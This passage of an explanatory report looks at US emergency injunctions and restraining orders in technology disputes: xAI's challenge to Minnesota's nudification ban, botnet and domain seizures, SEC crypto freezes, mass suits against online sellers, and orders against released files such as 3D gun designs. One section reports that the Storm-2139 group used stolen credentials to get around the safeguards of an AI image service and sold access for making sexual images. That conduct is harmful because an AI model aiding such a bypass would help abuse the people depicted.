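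xAI asked for a TRO on 29 July, three days before the law took effect. Judge Donovan Frank first asked the two sides to agree on a standstill, but they could not. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *X.AI LLC v. Keith Ellison* (2026), a two-page order dated 31 July, the judge refused the TRO because the delay suggested "that harm is not immediate", and set a hearing on a preliminary injunction for 19 August.

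The state's lawyers made the same point before that hearing. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) compared xAI with the challengers of a state ban on prediction markets that was also due to start on 1 August. They had sued between 19 May and 3 June, which left time for full argument before the ban began. The state also said that xAI's losses were only financial, and minor, because the company could adjust its tool.

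On 4 September, Judge Frank also refused the preliminary injunction. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes the finding that the balance of harms and the public interest tipped "steeply in favor of the State". The judge did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The law had already changed xAI's Grok in Minnesota before the ruling, according to Ticong's *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* (2026).

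xAI appealed the same day, and on 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, granted an injunction that lasts while the appeal proceeds. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) notes that xAI had disputed the finding of delay. The company got its order 65 days after it first asked, and 62 days after the law took effect.

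The appeals court's order was one sentence long and gave no reasons (Carmenaty, 2026, *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota’s AI “nudification” ban*), so it is impossible to say whether the judges rejected the finding of delay or thought xAI's free-speech claim outweighed it. Their decision is somewhat surprising, because in February the same court upheld a lower court's refusal to grant an injunction against Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes. The plaintiff in that case, a state legislator, had waited 16 months (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit*). xAI's delay is easier to excuse, because it waited under three months and sued before the law took effect.

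A plaintiff's delay in suing can also mislead a judge about how urgent the harm is. One woman whose account the state submitted to the court did not learn for more than seven months that a man had put fake pornographic images of her online. Judges should measure delay from when the plaintiff discovers the harm. A growing danger is harder to judge, because a judge may call the harm speculative if the plaintiff sues at the first sign, or not urgent if she waits for proof.

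### Orders against speech and code

A prior restraint is a government or court order that forbids speech before a final ruling that the speech is unlawful. US courts presume such orders unconstitutional. In the leading case, *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that let judges shut down "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspapers. The Court left room for exceptions, such as orders against publishing troop ships' sailing dates in wartime.

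An injunction can suppress speech more completely than a law that punishes it afterwards. Someone can publish in violation of a speech law and argue at trial that the law is unconstitutional, but someone who disobeys an injunction usually can't defend against a contempt charge by arguing that the injunction was unconstitutional, because they should have obeyed it and appealed. Minnesota's undressing law imposes penalties after the fact, so it isn't a prior restraint in the classic sense, and xAI attacked it as an overbroad, content-based restriction.

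The presumption is hard to overcome even when national security is at stake. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Stewart, in a concurrence, would have required proof that publication would "surely" cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the nation. In the formula, a judge must treat the harm of wrongly silencing someone as so large that a small chance of disaster can't outweigh it.

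In 1979, federal judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction that stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. He reasoned that a mistaken ruling against the magazine would infringe its rights, while a mistaken ruling against the government could open the way to nuclear annihilation. The government dropped the case later that year, after similar material had appeared elsewhere, so no appeals court ruled on his reasoning.

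The presumption has limits. The First Amendment doesn't protect child sexual abuse material, and judges regularly grant preliminary injunctions against copyright infringement.

Software is harder to classify because it both expresses ideas and performs tasks. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel treated encryption source code as speech and the government's export licensing of it as a prior restraint, but the court later withdrew the opinion. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an injunction against posting it because the order targeted what the program did.

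By that reasoning, an order to switch off an AI feature should survive a legal challenge more easily than an order against publishing a paper about it. An order against publishing the parameters of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, falls somewhere in between. People rarely read parameters to learn what someone thinks, which weakens the claim that they are protected speech, but a judge would still have to address that claim.

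### Whom an order may protect

A plaintiff who satisfies every factor may still get an order that protects nobody else. *Trump v. CASA* (June 2025) concerned injunctions that had blocked the president's order on birthright citizenship nationwide. The Supreme Court held, 6–3, that such "universal" injunctions probably exceed the power Congress gave federal courts. A judge may order only what is needed to give the plaintiffs complete relief.

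Other people can still benefit incidentally. The Court gave the example of a neighbour who plays loud music. An order to turn it down helps the whole street, because a judge can't make the music quieter for only one house. Technology cases will often depend on whether a company can limit the relief to the plaintiff. It can delete one woman's images, or block requests that use her photo, and leave an undressing feature running for everyone else. But to protect one plaintiff from the release of a dangerous file, it has to withhold the file from everyone.

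*CASA* left class actions available, in which a few people sue for a large group. The plaintiffs must show that the group qualifies as a class, and a very broad class is at risk on appeal. Six people who had observed or protested against immigration enforcement in Minnesota sued on behalf of everyone who did so or would in future, and won a preliminary injunction. The Eighth Circuit suspended the injunction in January 2026, saying it was unlikely to survive the government's appeal (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Eighth Circuit Suspends Injunction Related to Federal Immigration Enforcement in Minnesota*, 2026). The Supreme Court also left lower courts to decide how much relief a state needs when it sues over its own injuries. *CASA* does not apply to state court rulings under state law.

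The same limit applies to companies that challenge a law. xAI had asked the district court to bar enforcement of the Minnesota ban only against itself, although news reports described the ban as on hold. If the appeals court's injunction matches that request, Minnesota can still enforce the ban against every other undressing app.

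## Orders granted without hearing the other side: botnets, domains and crypto assets

A hearing lets the defendant argue their case, but it also gives them time to evade a court order. A botnet's operator can register a new domain name and point thousands of hijacked computers to it within minutes, and someone who holds cryptocurrency can move it just as fast. Plaintiffs in these cases therefore ask for an ex parte temporary restraining order.

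US courts accepted this reasoning long before botnets existed. In 1979, a federal appeals court held that the fashion house Louis Vuitton could get an order against sellers of counterfeit goods without warning them, because the sellers would otherwise have got rid of the evidence. In 2009, the Federal Trade Commission used an ex parte TRO to shut down Pricewert, an internet provider that hosted botnet controllers. Microsoft relied on both cases when it began suing botnet operators, as Hiller (2015) recounts in *Civil Cyber Conflict*.

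A secret delay can do less harm than a short warning. Microsoft filed its complaint against Rustock, a botnet that at one time sent about half of the world's spam, on 9 February 2011. Rustock was shut down on 17 March, according to *Taking Down Botnets*, the Senate testimony of Microsoft lawyer Boscovich (2014). The botnet could keep sending spam for those 36 days, but an hour's warning might have let its operators move the whole network out of reach.

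### The Waledac case

Microsoft brought its first lawsuit of this kind in February 2010, against a botnet called Waledac that could send 1.5 billion spam emails a day. Its operators hid by sending instructions from hard-to-trace servers to one layer of infected computers, which relayed them to infected home computers. But the machines used 277 domain names to find one another, and a federal court in Virginia could order VeriSign, the US company that runs the .com registry, to switch those names off.

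Microsoft filed its papers under seal and sued 27 "John Does", the unknown people who had registered the domain names. The judge issued the TRO on 22 February, as Prince (2010) reported in *Microsoft Wins Botnet Battle in Court*. The order required VeriSign to lock the names, remove them from the master list that makes .com addresses work, and preserve the evidence. All the names were offline within 48 hours. Microsoft notified the defendants only after that. It emailed every address in the registration records, published the court papers on a website with Chinese translations, and served the Chinese registrants within another day.

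Waledac's machines could also pass instructions directly to one another, so taking the domain names offline was not enough. Security researchers disrupted that channel at the same time, without needing VeriSign's help.

The order also affected at least one person who said he was innocent. Stephen Paluck owned debtbgonesite.com and had handed control of it to someone else. He told Microsoft he did not know the botnet was using it. Microsoft bought the domain from him and helped him clean his computer. Microsoft had expected such cases and added extra John Does to the complaint to protect the rights of innocent owners.

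None of the operators came to court, though they evidently knew about the case. Microsoft's *R.I.P. Waledac* (2010) describes an attempt to knock the company's law firm offline and a threat against one of the researchers. On 27 October, the judge entered a default judgment because nobody had answered the complaint, and transferred the domains to Microsoft permanently.

Microsoft reported that communication within the botnet remained cut off and that it saw no new infections. Existing infections declined slowly. Microsoft counted nearly 64,000 infected internet addresses in late July 2010 and just over 58,000 on 30 August, a pace at which the number would halve about every nine months. Anyone who regained control of the domains could have used the infected computers again, so a 14-day order would have achieved little without the permanent transfer. Within months, a new botnet called Kelihos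 appeared with much of Waledac's code, and Microsoft returned to the same court in September 2011 to shut it down.

### Redirecting the infected machines

Later orders let the plaintiff receive the infected computers' connections instead of just cutting them off. In a technique called sinkholing, the registry points the botnet's domains to a server that the plaintiff controls. When infected computers connect to that server, the plaintiff can see their IP addresses, so their internet providers can warn the owners.

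The US Department of Justice went further in April 2011 against Coreflood, malware that stole banking passwords and had infected an estimated two million computers. Under a TRO, the government seized 29 domain names and five servers, put its own servers in their place and sent the malware a command to stop running. The judge allowed the government to send the command only to computers reasonably likely to be in the United States, and barred it from looking at their contents. The FBI removed the malware only from computers whose owners agreed in writing. Hiller reports evidence that the operation removed Coreflood from about 90% of infected US computers.

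That is a far better result than Waledac's slow decline, but sending commands to strangers' computers is risky. A representative of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, said that if nothing horrible happened, it would be through luck and "surprising politeness" from the malware's authors. The stop command worked on machines in hospitals and airports, where a crash could have done more damage than the malware.

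Microsoft obtained similar powers in 2013 against Citadel, a family of more than 1,400 botnets. The order let Microsoft install a file that stopped the malware on infected computers. The order also required registries to hand over domain names that the botnets had not yet registered but might use later.

### How soon the criminals return

The best measurements come from police seizures of "booters", websites that sell attacks meant to overwhelm a target's internet connection. The police used criminal powers rather than civil TROs, but they also took domain names without warning, so the results are a reasonable guide to the likely effects of TROs.

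*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) examines two waves of domain seizures against booters, which are DDoS-for-hire services. In December 2022, the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to the 48 largest booters, about half of those then operating. More than half of the seized sites came back, typically within one day. Police seized 13 more domains in May 2023, and every one of those booters returned, typically within two days. The new sites looked much like the old ones but had 80–90% fewer visitors.

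The first wave reduced attacks worldwide by 20–40%, but the second had hardly any effect. Across all their data, Vu and colleagues found that the reduction lasted about six weeks at most. Even if the first wave's effect held for the full six weeks, it prevented only 2–5% of a year's attacks.

Some operators prepare for a seizure by registering a spare domain, so taking the first one without warning does little to stop them. After the FBI took 15 booter domains in December 2018, one service was drawing substantial traffic at a new address within three days, and customers could log in with their old passwords. Its operator had registered the new address six months earlier and left it unused, according to *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019).

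Botnets recover in a similar way. *Marked for Disruption* (Ife, Shen and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier study of spam, which found that most takedowns had little effect after six weeks, though those that included a seizure had the longest-lasting effect. Ife and colleagues followed three malware operations for a year using download records from 12 million computers. After the takedowns, the operators moved their activity elsewhere or carried on regardless.

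Seizures may do more by frightening customers than by disabling machines. Vu and colleagues found that forum users came to see booters as less safe and that some operators left the business. British police had also set up fake booters, which attracted customers and then warned them they were breaking the law. In an earlier campaign, a few thousand pounds' worth of search advertisements with similar warnings kept attacks on UK targets flat for six months while attacks elsewhere rose. The effect lasted longer than that of seizing 49 domains, and the advertisements required no court order. *How to Disrupt a Market* (2026), an economics paper on online criminal markets, likewise concludes that partly disrupting deliveries works well because it makes the market less efficient and cuts sellers' earnings.

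### Storm-2139 and later cases

Microsoft first used this procedure to protect a generative AI service in December 2024. A group it calls Storm-2139 had collected customers' access credentials from public sources, used them to get into Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, and altered the service to bypass its safeguards. The group resold this access with instructions for making harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities.

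Microsoft sued ten John Does under seal in Virginia. The court granted a TRO and then a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website the group depended on. When the court unsealed the papers in January 2025, members began speculating in their chat channels about who the John Does were. Some posted personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers. Others emailed those lawyers to blame fellow members, and one described a proxy service with more than 3,500 users. In February, Microsoft named four alleged developers, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, in *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025). It said it had also identified two people in the United States but was withholding their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

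The tips and the public naming may have mattered more than the seizure. Microsoft hosted the AI service, so it could cancel stolen credentials and strengthen its safeguards without a court order. It had discovered the abuse in July 2024, about five months before it sued, according to teiss, a cybersecurity news site. The court order gave Microsoft control of a website and a way to gather evidence about the people behind it. Microsoft called this an effective disruption but did not publish counts of abusive images from before and after. There was evidence that the group had also targeted other AI providers.

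Microsoft has since used civil orders against several larger criminal services, often alongside police. The table draws on Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* and, for the last row, Greig's (2026) *Microsoft takes down 3 major phishing platforms used by Chinese cybercriminals*. Most of the harm figures are Microsoft's own.

| Date | Target | Harm before the action | What the operation took |
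|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Lumma, a program that steals passwords | More than 394,000 infected computers in about two months | About 2,300 domains |
| September 2025 | RaccoonO365, which sold phishing kits | At least 5,000 stolen logins | 338 domains |
| January 2026 | RedVDS, which rented virtual computers to fraudsters | About $70 million in reported US losses | Its marketplace and customer portals |
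| Early 2026 | Tycoon 2FA, which got past two-step logins | An estimated 96,000 victims since 2023 | 330 domains |
| October 2026 | YAM Store, CoGUI and Iron Man, three phishing platforms | More than 750 million messages since January | Domains, number not reported |

RedVDS rented its machines from a British host, so Microsoft needed an English order as well as one from Florida. A US court can easily reach a .com domain wherever its owner lives, but it has much less power over a server in another country. Computer Weekly's *Microsoft DCU uses UK courts to hunt down cyber criminals* describes the English case as Microsoft's first civil action outside the United States.

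Courts have also adapted to criminals who rebuild. In some cases, they appoint a monitor to oversee the injunction for years, so that Microsoft can quickly take down new domains without filing another lawsuit. One monitor supervised a case against Chinese state hackers from December 2021 until June 2025. The booter studies suggest that this kind of continuing pressure is necessary, not just a single surprise takedown. Microsoft's staff don't expect a permanent victory either. In May 2026, after the company disrupted Fox Tempest, a service that made malware look like trusted software, the head of its crimes unit said, "These actors will adapt" (Piracy Monitor, *Fox Tempest malware-signing service taken down by Microsoft*).

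### The No-IP seizure

The worst known failure of this method came in 2014, when Microsoft targeted the domains of a legitimate company, Vitalwerks of Reno, Nevada. Vitalwerks runs No-IP, a service that gives a device a fixed name even when its internet address changes. People use it to reach a home server or a security camera, for example, but criminals were also using it to control two families of malware.

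On 26 June, a federal judge in Nevada granted Microsoft an ex parte TRO over 23 of No-IP's domains, and Microsoft took control of them on 30 June. It planned to block 18,472 names under those domains, according to CRN's *Microsoft Gives Back Some Domains Seized From No-IP.com*, and pass all other traffic through. But its servers could not handle the volume, and nearly five million names stopped working, only about 0.4% of which Microsoft had meant to block. No-IP's *Details on Microsoft Takeover* put the number of unreachable customer websites and devices at 1.8 million.

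No-IP had 18 of the 23 domains back by 3 July, but the last users waited nearly a week, as Lemos (2014) reported in *No-IP Domain System Users Return Online After Microsoft Takedown*. Microsoft and Vitalwerks announced a settlement on 9 July. Microsoft accepted that Vitalwerks had not knowingly been involved with the malware and later apologised to No-IP's customers. The terms are confidential, so it isn't clear whether anyone received compensation. The seizure hurt the malware operators, according to The Register (2014), but they were a tiny fraction of the people it affected.

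Surprise made sense against the criminals, who could have switched to other names, but much less sense against Vitalwerks, an established business with a known address and no reason to help them escape. A confidential call to the company might have been enough to block the 18,472 names. If Microsoft didn't trust Vitalwerks, the judge could still have heard from its engineers in a closed session. They could have told the court how much traffic the domains carried, which Microsoft got wrong. Microsoft instead assured the judge in its brief that Vitalwerks would "suffer no harm", according to a passage that a reader posted under DShield's *Microsoft No-IP Takedown* (2014).

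The digital-rights group EFF compared the seizure to locking up a whole shopping mall because of one shop run by the mafia. EFF thought the plan could have worked with enough servers, so its criticism was partly about capacity. A judge can reduce the risk to lawful domains fairly easily by requiring the plaintiff to test its filter on a small share of the traffic first, or by ordering it to return the domains automatically if lawful names stop working.

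### Telegram and DEBT Box

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investments, has used emergency orders to stop a token launch and a suspected flight of money. The order against the token launch held up much better.

The messaging company Telegram had raised about $1.7 billion by selling rights to a future cryptocurrency called Grams, which it promised to deliver by 31 October 2019. The SEC argued that this was an unregistered sale of securities, because the first buyers would resell the Grams to the public. On 11 October, it sued in New York and obtained a temporary restraining order the same day. After delivery, buyers around the world could have traded the Grams within minutes, and no court could have recovered them. Telegram agreed to delay delivery until the judge had heard both sides.

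Five months later, on 24 March 2020, Judge Kevin Castel granted a preliminary injunction, finding that the SEC would probably win. Soon afterwards he refused to let Telegram deliver Grams even to foreign buyers. Telegram gave up the project in May, and in June it agreed to return more than $1.2 billion to investors and pay an $18.5 million penalty. The order stopped the company's launch, but Telegram had already published the software. Outside developers used it to build their own networks, one of which became the basis of the cryptocurrency Toncoin.

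On 26 July 2023, the SEC filed a sealed complaint against DEBT Box, a crypto business in Utah, alleging a fraud of nearly $50 million and asking for an ex parte freeze of the defendants' assets. Judge Robert Shelby heard the request two days later and was ready to refuse it. The SEC had argued, based partly on a New York precedent, that it did not have to prove irreparable harm. The judge held that courts in Utah had to apply all four of the usual factors, including irreparable harm.

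After a break, the SEC's lawyer told the judge that the defendants had closed about 33 bank accounts "even in the last 48 hours". The judge treated this as the most important evidence of irreparable harm, froze the assets and appointed a receiver to run the company.

Nobody had closed any accounts in those 48 hours. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Digital Licensing et al* (2024), the SEC's records showed 24 closed accounts, and banks had closed at least half of them. One defendant's bank had closed its US accounts, and the $720,000 in them had gone to a credit union in Sandy, Utah. The SEC had said that the defendant emptied those accounts as part of a move overseas. The last known transfer to the United Arab Emirates was in December 2022, seven months before the hearing. The SEC also claimed that the defendants had blocked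 its investigators on social media, although it had told the judge that the investigation was secret.

The freeze lasted 70 days. The judge had said he would keep renewing it unless someone objected, and he renewed it repeatedly. The defendants first asked him to lift it on 12 September, and he did so on 6 October. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2024) points out that an order like this can halt a business and panic its customers overnight, so getting it lifted after ten weeks may be too late to prevent the damage.

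The SEC's head of enforcement apologised in December and ordered training for the staff involved, Fortune (2023) reported. In March 2024, the judge found that the agency had acted in bad faith and ordered it to pay the legal costs that the TRO and the receiver had caused. Schwartz (2024), in *Judge slams SEC for ‘gross abuse of power’ in crypto case*, called the sanctions unprecedented. The court later set the sum at about $1.8 million and dismissed the case without prejudice, which left the SEC free to sue again. The defendants recovered these costs only because the SEC had misled the court. The federal government posts no bond, so they would probably have had to pay the costs themselves if the SEC had made an honest mistake.

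Much of the difference between the two cases comes from the evidence each judge had. Judge Castel could read the delivery date in Telegram's contracts, and the two sides argued mainly about the law. Judge Shelby had to rely on one lawyer's account of recent bank activity, with nobody there to correct it. US ethics rules require a lawyer at an ex parte hearing to disclose all the important facts, including the unhelpful ones, but a judge can't tell at the time whether the lawyer has done so. Asking for the bank statements behind the "48 hours" claim would have exposed the problem.

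### Mass orders against online sellers

Ex parte orders are supposed to be exceptional, but owners of trademarks, copyrights and patents now obtain them in bulk against online merchants, many of them in China. These cases are called "Schedule A" lawsuits, after the sealed list of defendants attached to the complaint. The plaintiff gets a temporary restraining order and sends it to a marketplace such as Amazon, which freezes the sellers' accounts. Many sellers first learn of the case when they can't access their money, and then settle to get it back.

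Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, is the best-known critic of the practice. In *A SAD Scheme of Abusive Intellectual Property Litigation* (2023), he argues that it lets plaintiffs extract settlements without properly serving the complaint or showing that the court has power over the defendants. He dates the start of the practice to 2013 and its sharp growth to 2020. In *The “SAD” Scheme*, he estimates that by June 2025 plaintiffs had filed 7,700 cases, 88% of them in the Chicago area, against more than 1.5 million defendants. That is an average of almost 200 defendants per case, which leaves a judge little time to consider each one.

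Rights-holders reply that they have no other practical way to stop counterfeiters. The sellers are often beyond the reach of US courts, and a seller who is warned can empty an account and reopen under another name. Suing a seller individually would often cost more than the seller's account contains. A draft law-review article, *Beyond the Brick-and-Mortar Paradigm*, defended the lawsuits by arguing that online counterfeiting differs from the kind that traditional trademark enforcement was built for. Goldman dismissed it in *Another Shill Article Tries to Normalize the SAD Scheme*, and later noted that the journal would no longer publish it.

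The argument that sellers will move their assets out of reach is a good one against a real counterfeiter, and Louis Vuitton won with essentially the same argument in 1979. But it isn't evidence that the sellers on a given list are counterfeiters. Nobody seems to have measured what share of them are, and we can't infer it from the settlements, because an innocent seller with a frozen account also has a strong reason to pay.

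What happens when sellers do fight back suggests that the error rate is not small. Judge John Kness of the federal court in Chicago wrote in August 2025 that Schedule A defendants now regularly contest the asset freezes and other issues, "often with success". Goldman (2025), in *The SAD Scheme “Should No Longer Be Perpetuated in Its Present Form”*, quotes the opinion at length. The judge added that many cases now involve design patents and even patents on inventions, which a court can hardly assess in an emergency with only one side present. A fake logo may be obvious from a screenshot, but patent infringement rarely is. (Sellers who fight are probably more likely to be innocent than those who don't, so their success rate overstates the errors across the whole list.)

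According to slides by the law firm Baker Botts, success rates are extremely high for these TROs, because nobody opposes them, and lowest for preliminary injunctions. The firm also notes that marketplaces sometimes keep accounts frozen well after the 14-day TRO has expired. In those cases, the time limit in Rule 65 gives sellers little protection, because a marketplace that fears liability has little reason to release the money quickly.

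Few of these disputes reach an appeals court, since most sellers settle or never appear. The Daily Journal reported that in one appeal, four law professors, including Goldman, urged the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, to curb the practice.

Plaintiffs have paid little when sellers were wrongly restrained. In a New York case that Goldman describes, two such sellers received less than $20,000 from the plaintiff's bond, and the court did not look into the other defendants. Goldman proposes stricter sanctions and filing fees that rise with the number of defendants. A federal civil complaint costs $405 to file, so a plaintiff who sues 200 sellers together pays about $2 for each. Suing them separately would cost $81,000 in filing fees, which would give plaintiffs a reason to check each seller before suing.

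## Orders against files and information that have already been released

Seizing a domain name without warning works because there is only one of it. But every copy of a published file is as good as the original, and no court can find them all. An injunction can still make the file harder for casual users to find, stop the original publisher from distributing it, or block the release of further material. Four US disputes, over gun designs, bank records, subway tickets and a film, give some idea of how effective such injunctions are.

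### The 3D-printed gun files

Defense Distributed, a Texas company founded by Cody Wilson, publishes design files for making guns on a 3D printer. People downloaded the files for its first gun about 100,000 times in 2013 before the State Department told the company to stop publishing them, according to ABC13's *3D-printed guns*. The department treated posting the files online as an export because foreigners could download them, and exporting weapons or related technical data on the US Munitions List requires a licence. Wilson sued, but federal courts refused to suspend the restriction while the case continued.

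The government settled in 2018. On 27 July, the State Department temporarily changed the list and sent Wilson a letter approving "unlimited distribution" of the files. He had announced a launch on 1 August but posted them at once, several days early, because opponents had begun suing to stop him, his lawyer Josh Blackman told the Austin American-Statesman (*3D-printer gun plans proliferate despite court action*, 2018). By 29 July, more than 1,000 people had downloaded plans for an AR-15-style rifle, according to a count by Pennsylvania's attorney general reported in the Washington Examiner (*More than 1,000 people download plans to 3-D print AR-15-style guns*).

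Eight states and the District of Columbia sued on 30 July, and Judge Robert Lasnik in Seattle granted a TRO the next afternoon. *State of Washington et al v. United States Department of State* (Lasnik, 2018) restrained only the federal government. It required the State Department to act as if it had never changed the list or sent the letter, which put the files back under export rules that apply to everyone. Wilson took them down shortly afterwards. Blackman acknowledged that strangers who posted copies now also risked breaking federal law, though he said the government had never prosecuted anyone for it. An order that revives a general rule can therefore affect people whom Rule 65 would not bind, but only if someone enforces the rule.

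The files stayed easy to find. Gun-rights activists had posted eight sets of them at CodeIsFreeSpeech.com. By 6 a.m. the next day, the site reported more than 100,000 hits and nearly 1.5 terabytes of downloads, according to The Washington Times (2018). That is up to 15 megabytes per hit, far more than a page of text needs, so many visitors presumably downloaded the files. The Washington Times later reported that the site had counted 1.4 million requests by 20 August, though one visitor can make many requests. Facebook and Reddit had meanwhile changed their rules to keep people from sharing the plans.

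Wilson claimed that the court action had driven more people to download the files (West, 2018, *US 'crypto-anarchist' sees 3D-printed guns as fundamental right*). He had an interest in saying so, and the settlement was already national news. Nobody knows how many people would have downloaded the files if his site had stayed up.

Judge Lasnik replaced the TRO with a preliminary injunction on 27 August. The company argued that the order was pointless because nine of the files were already online. Lasnik answered that a file that takes skill to find elsewhere on the internet is less accessible than one on the company's website. He added that the company had not yet released many of its files and would develop more. He also thought the company's "dogged pursuit" of the right to publish suggested that further publication would do harm. This argument is weaker, because Wilson was also fighting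 for a principle.

The judge assumed, without deciding, that the company had a free-speech right to share the files. He noted that the company could still email or mail them to people within the United States. The next day, Wilson announced that he would sell them on flash drives, as Bellon (2018) reported in *3-D printed gun blueprints for sale after U.S. court order, group says*. The injunction had ended free, anonymous downloads from the best-known source, but Americans willing to pay and give an address could still buy the same files. The company sold them until November, when New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to unlicensed people in the state.

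On 12 November 2019, Judge Lasnik of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington ruled for the states in the full case, finding that the State Department had broken the law by failing to give Congress 30 days' notice (*State of Washington et al v. United States Department of State*, 2019). The government tried again in January 2020 with formal rules that moved the files from the Munitions List to a list run by the Commerce Department. Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia sued, and another judge blocked the move on 6 March.

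The Ninth Circuit vacated that second injunction on 27 April 2021, by two votes to one. *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (Nelson, 2021) held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing such decisions. The appeals court called Judge Lasnik's contrary reading of the statute erroneous, but it did not overturn the 2019 ruling, because it had already dismissed that appeal as moot. The injunction remained in force until 26 May, according to the Federal Register (2021). The files had therefore stayed on the Munitions List for almost 34 months under orders that, on the Ninth Circuit's reading, the courts had no power to make. Judge Lasnik had required no bond for the TRO, so there was no security from which to compensate Defense Distributed.

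The files were still partly regulated even then, because the Commerce Department's rule also covers gun files posted online. Defense Distributed had put its files back on its website in 2020 (Krause, 2026, *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*). It now screens visitors and refuses people outside the United States and anyone in New Jersey without a federal firearms licence. It restricts access in New Jersey because of the state's criminal law, which has outlasted every injunction in the case.

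### The WikiLeaks domain

The Swiss bank Julius Baer sued WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents, on 6 February 2008. The bank said the site had posted confidential and forged records about its clients. WikiLeaks didn't respond, but the bank got Dynadot, the California company that managed the domain name wikileaks.org, to agree to disable the name. Judge Jeffrey White approved the agreement on 15 February. He also issued a temporary restraining order that forbade WikiLeaks to display the records.

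The order against Dynadot cut off the main address of an entire website because of one set of documents, but it did not make those documents inaccessible. The site, its mirrors and some of the bank's records remained online, according to FindLaw's *Wikileaks Is Spared a Shutdown as a Federal Judge Reverses Course*.

Judge White dissolved the injunction on 29 February, two weeks after approving it. He found that it had had "exactly the opposite effect as was intended" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2008). Mirror sites in several countries had spread the documents, and the public had learned where to look from press coverage of the order. He also doubted that a US federal court could hear a dispute between a foreign bank and a foreign website owner. Nobody had raised these problems earlier because only the bank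 and Dynadot had attended the first hearing. The bank soon moved to drop the case (Digital Media Law Project, 2008).

The judge suggested that, if the court had jurisdiction, a better order might have required WikiLeaks only to black out details that identified clients. This would have addressed the privacy problem without silencing the site, but only WikiLeaks could have made the redactions, and it had ignored the court until then. The redactions also would not have changed the copies on mirrors run by other people.

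### The Boston subway talk

In August 2008, three MIT students planned to give a talk at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, on weaknesses in the Boston subway's fare cards. They also promised to release software tools for exploiting those weaknesses. They met the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA) on 5 August and agreed to give it a summary of the flaws, according to the Digital Media Law Project. The MBTA sued on Friday 8 August and got a TRO on Saturday, and the students cancelled their Sunday talk.

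The order stopped the students from speaking, but the organisers had already given attendees a disc with the slides. The MBTA then made the leak worse by filing public court documents that contained enough detail for readers to repeat the attack, as The Tech (2008), MIT's student newspaper, reported.

The students' software, by contrast, was not yet public. A correction to The Tech's *Students’ Subway Security Talk Canceled by Court Order* (2008) withdrew an earlier statement that the software had been online. The order could therefore have delayed the release of a ready-made tool, although the students said they had always meant to leave out a detail an attacker would need.

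The ten-day TRO was too short for the MBTA to repair its fare system, so it asked the court to extend the restraint for about five months. Judge George O'Toole refused and threw out the TRO on 19 August, the day it was due to expire (Zetter, 2008, *Federal Judge Throws Out Gag Order Against Boston Students in Subway Case*). The MBTA had relied on a computer-crime law that he thought probably covered sending harmful code to a computer, not giving a talk to an audience.

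### *Garcia v. Google*

Cindy Lee Garcia acted in what she thought was an adventure film. The producer instead used five seconds of her performance in *Innocence of Muslims*, an anti-Islamic film, and dubbed over her voice so she seemed to insult the Prophet Muhammad. After the trailer appeared on YouTube in July 2012, she received death threats. She asked a federal court to order Google, YouTube's owner, to remove the trailer, arguing that she held a copyright in her performance.

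The trial judge refused in November 2012, partly because the trailer had already been online for five months and removing it was unlikely to prevent the harm. On 19 February 2014, a divided Ninth Circuit panel disagreed. It gave Google 24 hours to remove every copy from its services and told it to take reasonable steps against new uploads. Google also had to keep the order secret until the court published its opinion a week later.

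A larger panel of the same court dissolved the order on 18 May 2015, after 453 days. It held that Garcia was unlikely to own a copyright in her five-second performance and that copyright law is not meant to protect people from threats, however serious. It also objected that the order had suppressed a politically important film at the centre of an international controversy.

The trailer had been public for about 19 months when Google had to remove it. The order did not cover copies on other companies' websites. Removing the film from the largest video site probably reduced casual viewing, but there seems to be no evidence that it made Garcia any safer. People who wanted to judge the film for themselves lost the most convenient way to watch it for 15 months.

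### What these orders changed

The evidence that such orders slow casual access is weakest where the order made news. In the gun and WikiLeaks cases, supporters posted copies and reporters publicized them. Garcia's order was more likely to slow access because it covered the service most people would search first and required Google to block new uploads. A plaintiff who mainly wants obscurity may do better with a quiet request to a few large platforms than with a lawsuit against a publisher who welcomes the attention.

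Orders were better at controlling the original publisher, if the court could reach them. Wilson took his files down within hours and the students did not give their talk, but WikiLeaks ignored its TRO. Controlling the publisher has some value even when copies exist, because a sale by post creates a record of the buyer, while a free download leaves the publisher with little idea who has the file. The benefit is limited if the buyer can quickly put the file back online.

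Judge Lasnik's point about files that did not yet exist was probably the best argument for the gun injunction. An order that comes too late to stop the release of one design may still stop the release of later versions. But it restrains only people who obey it, and others can improve a design once they have it. In March 2020, while the gun files were still on the Munitions List, a different group released the FGC-9, a semi-automatic gun that people can make at home without any regulated gun parts. The subway case is more encouraging on this point, because only the students had their software.

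### Recalling an open-weight AI model

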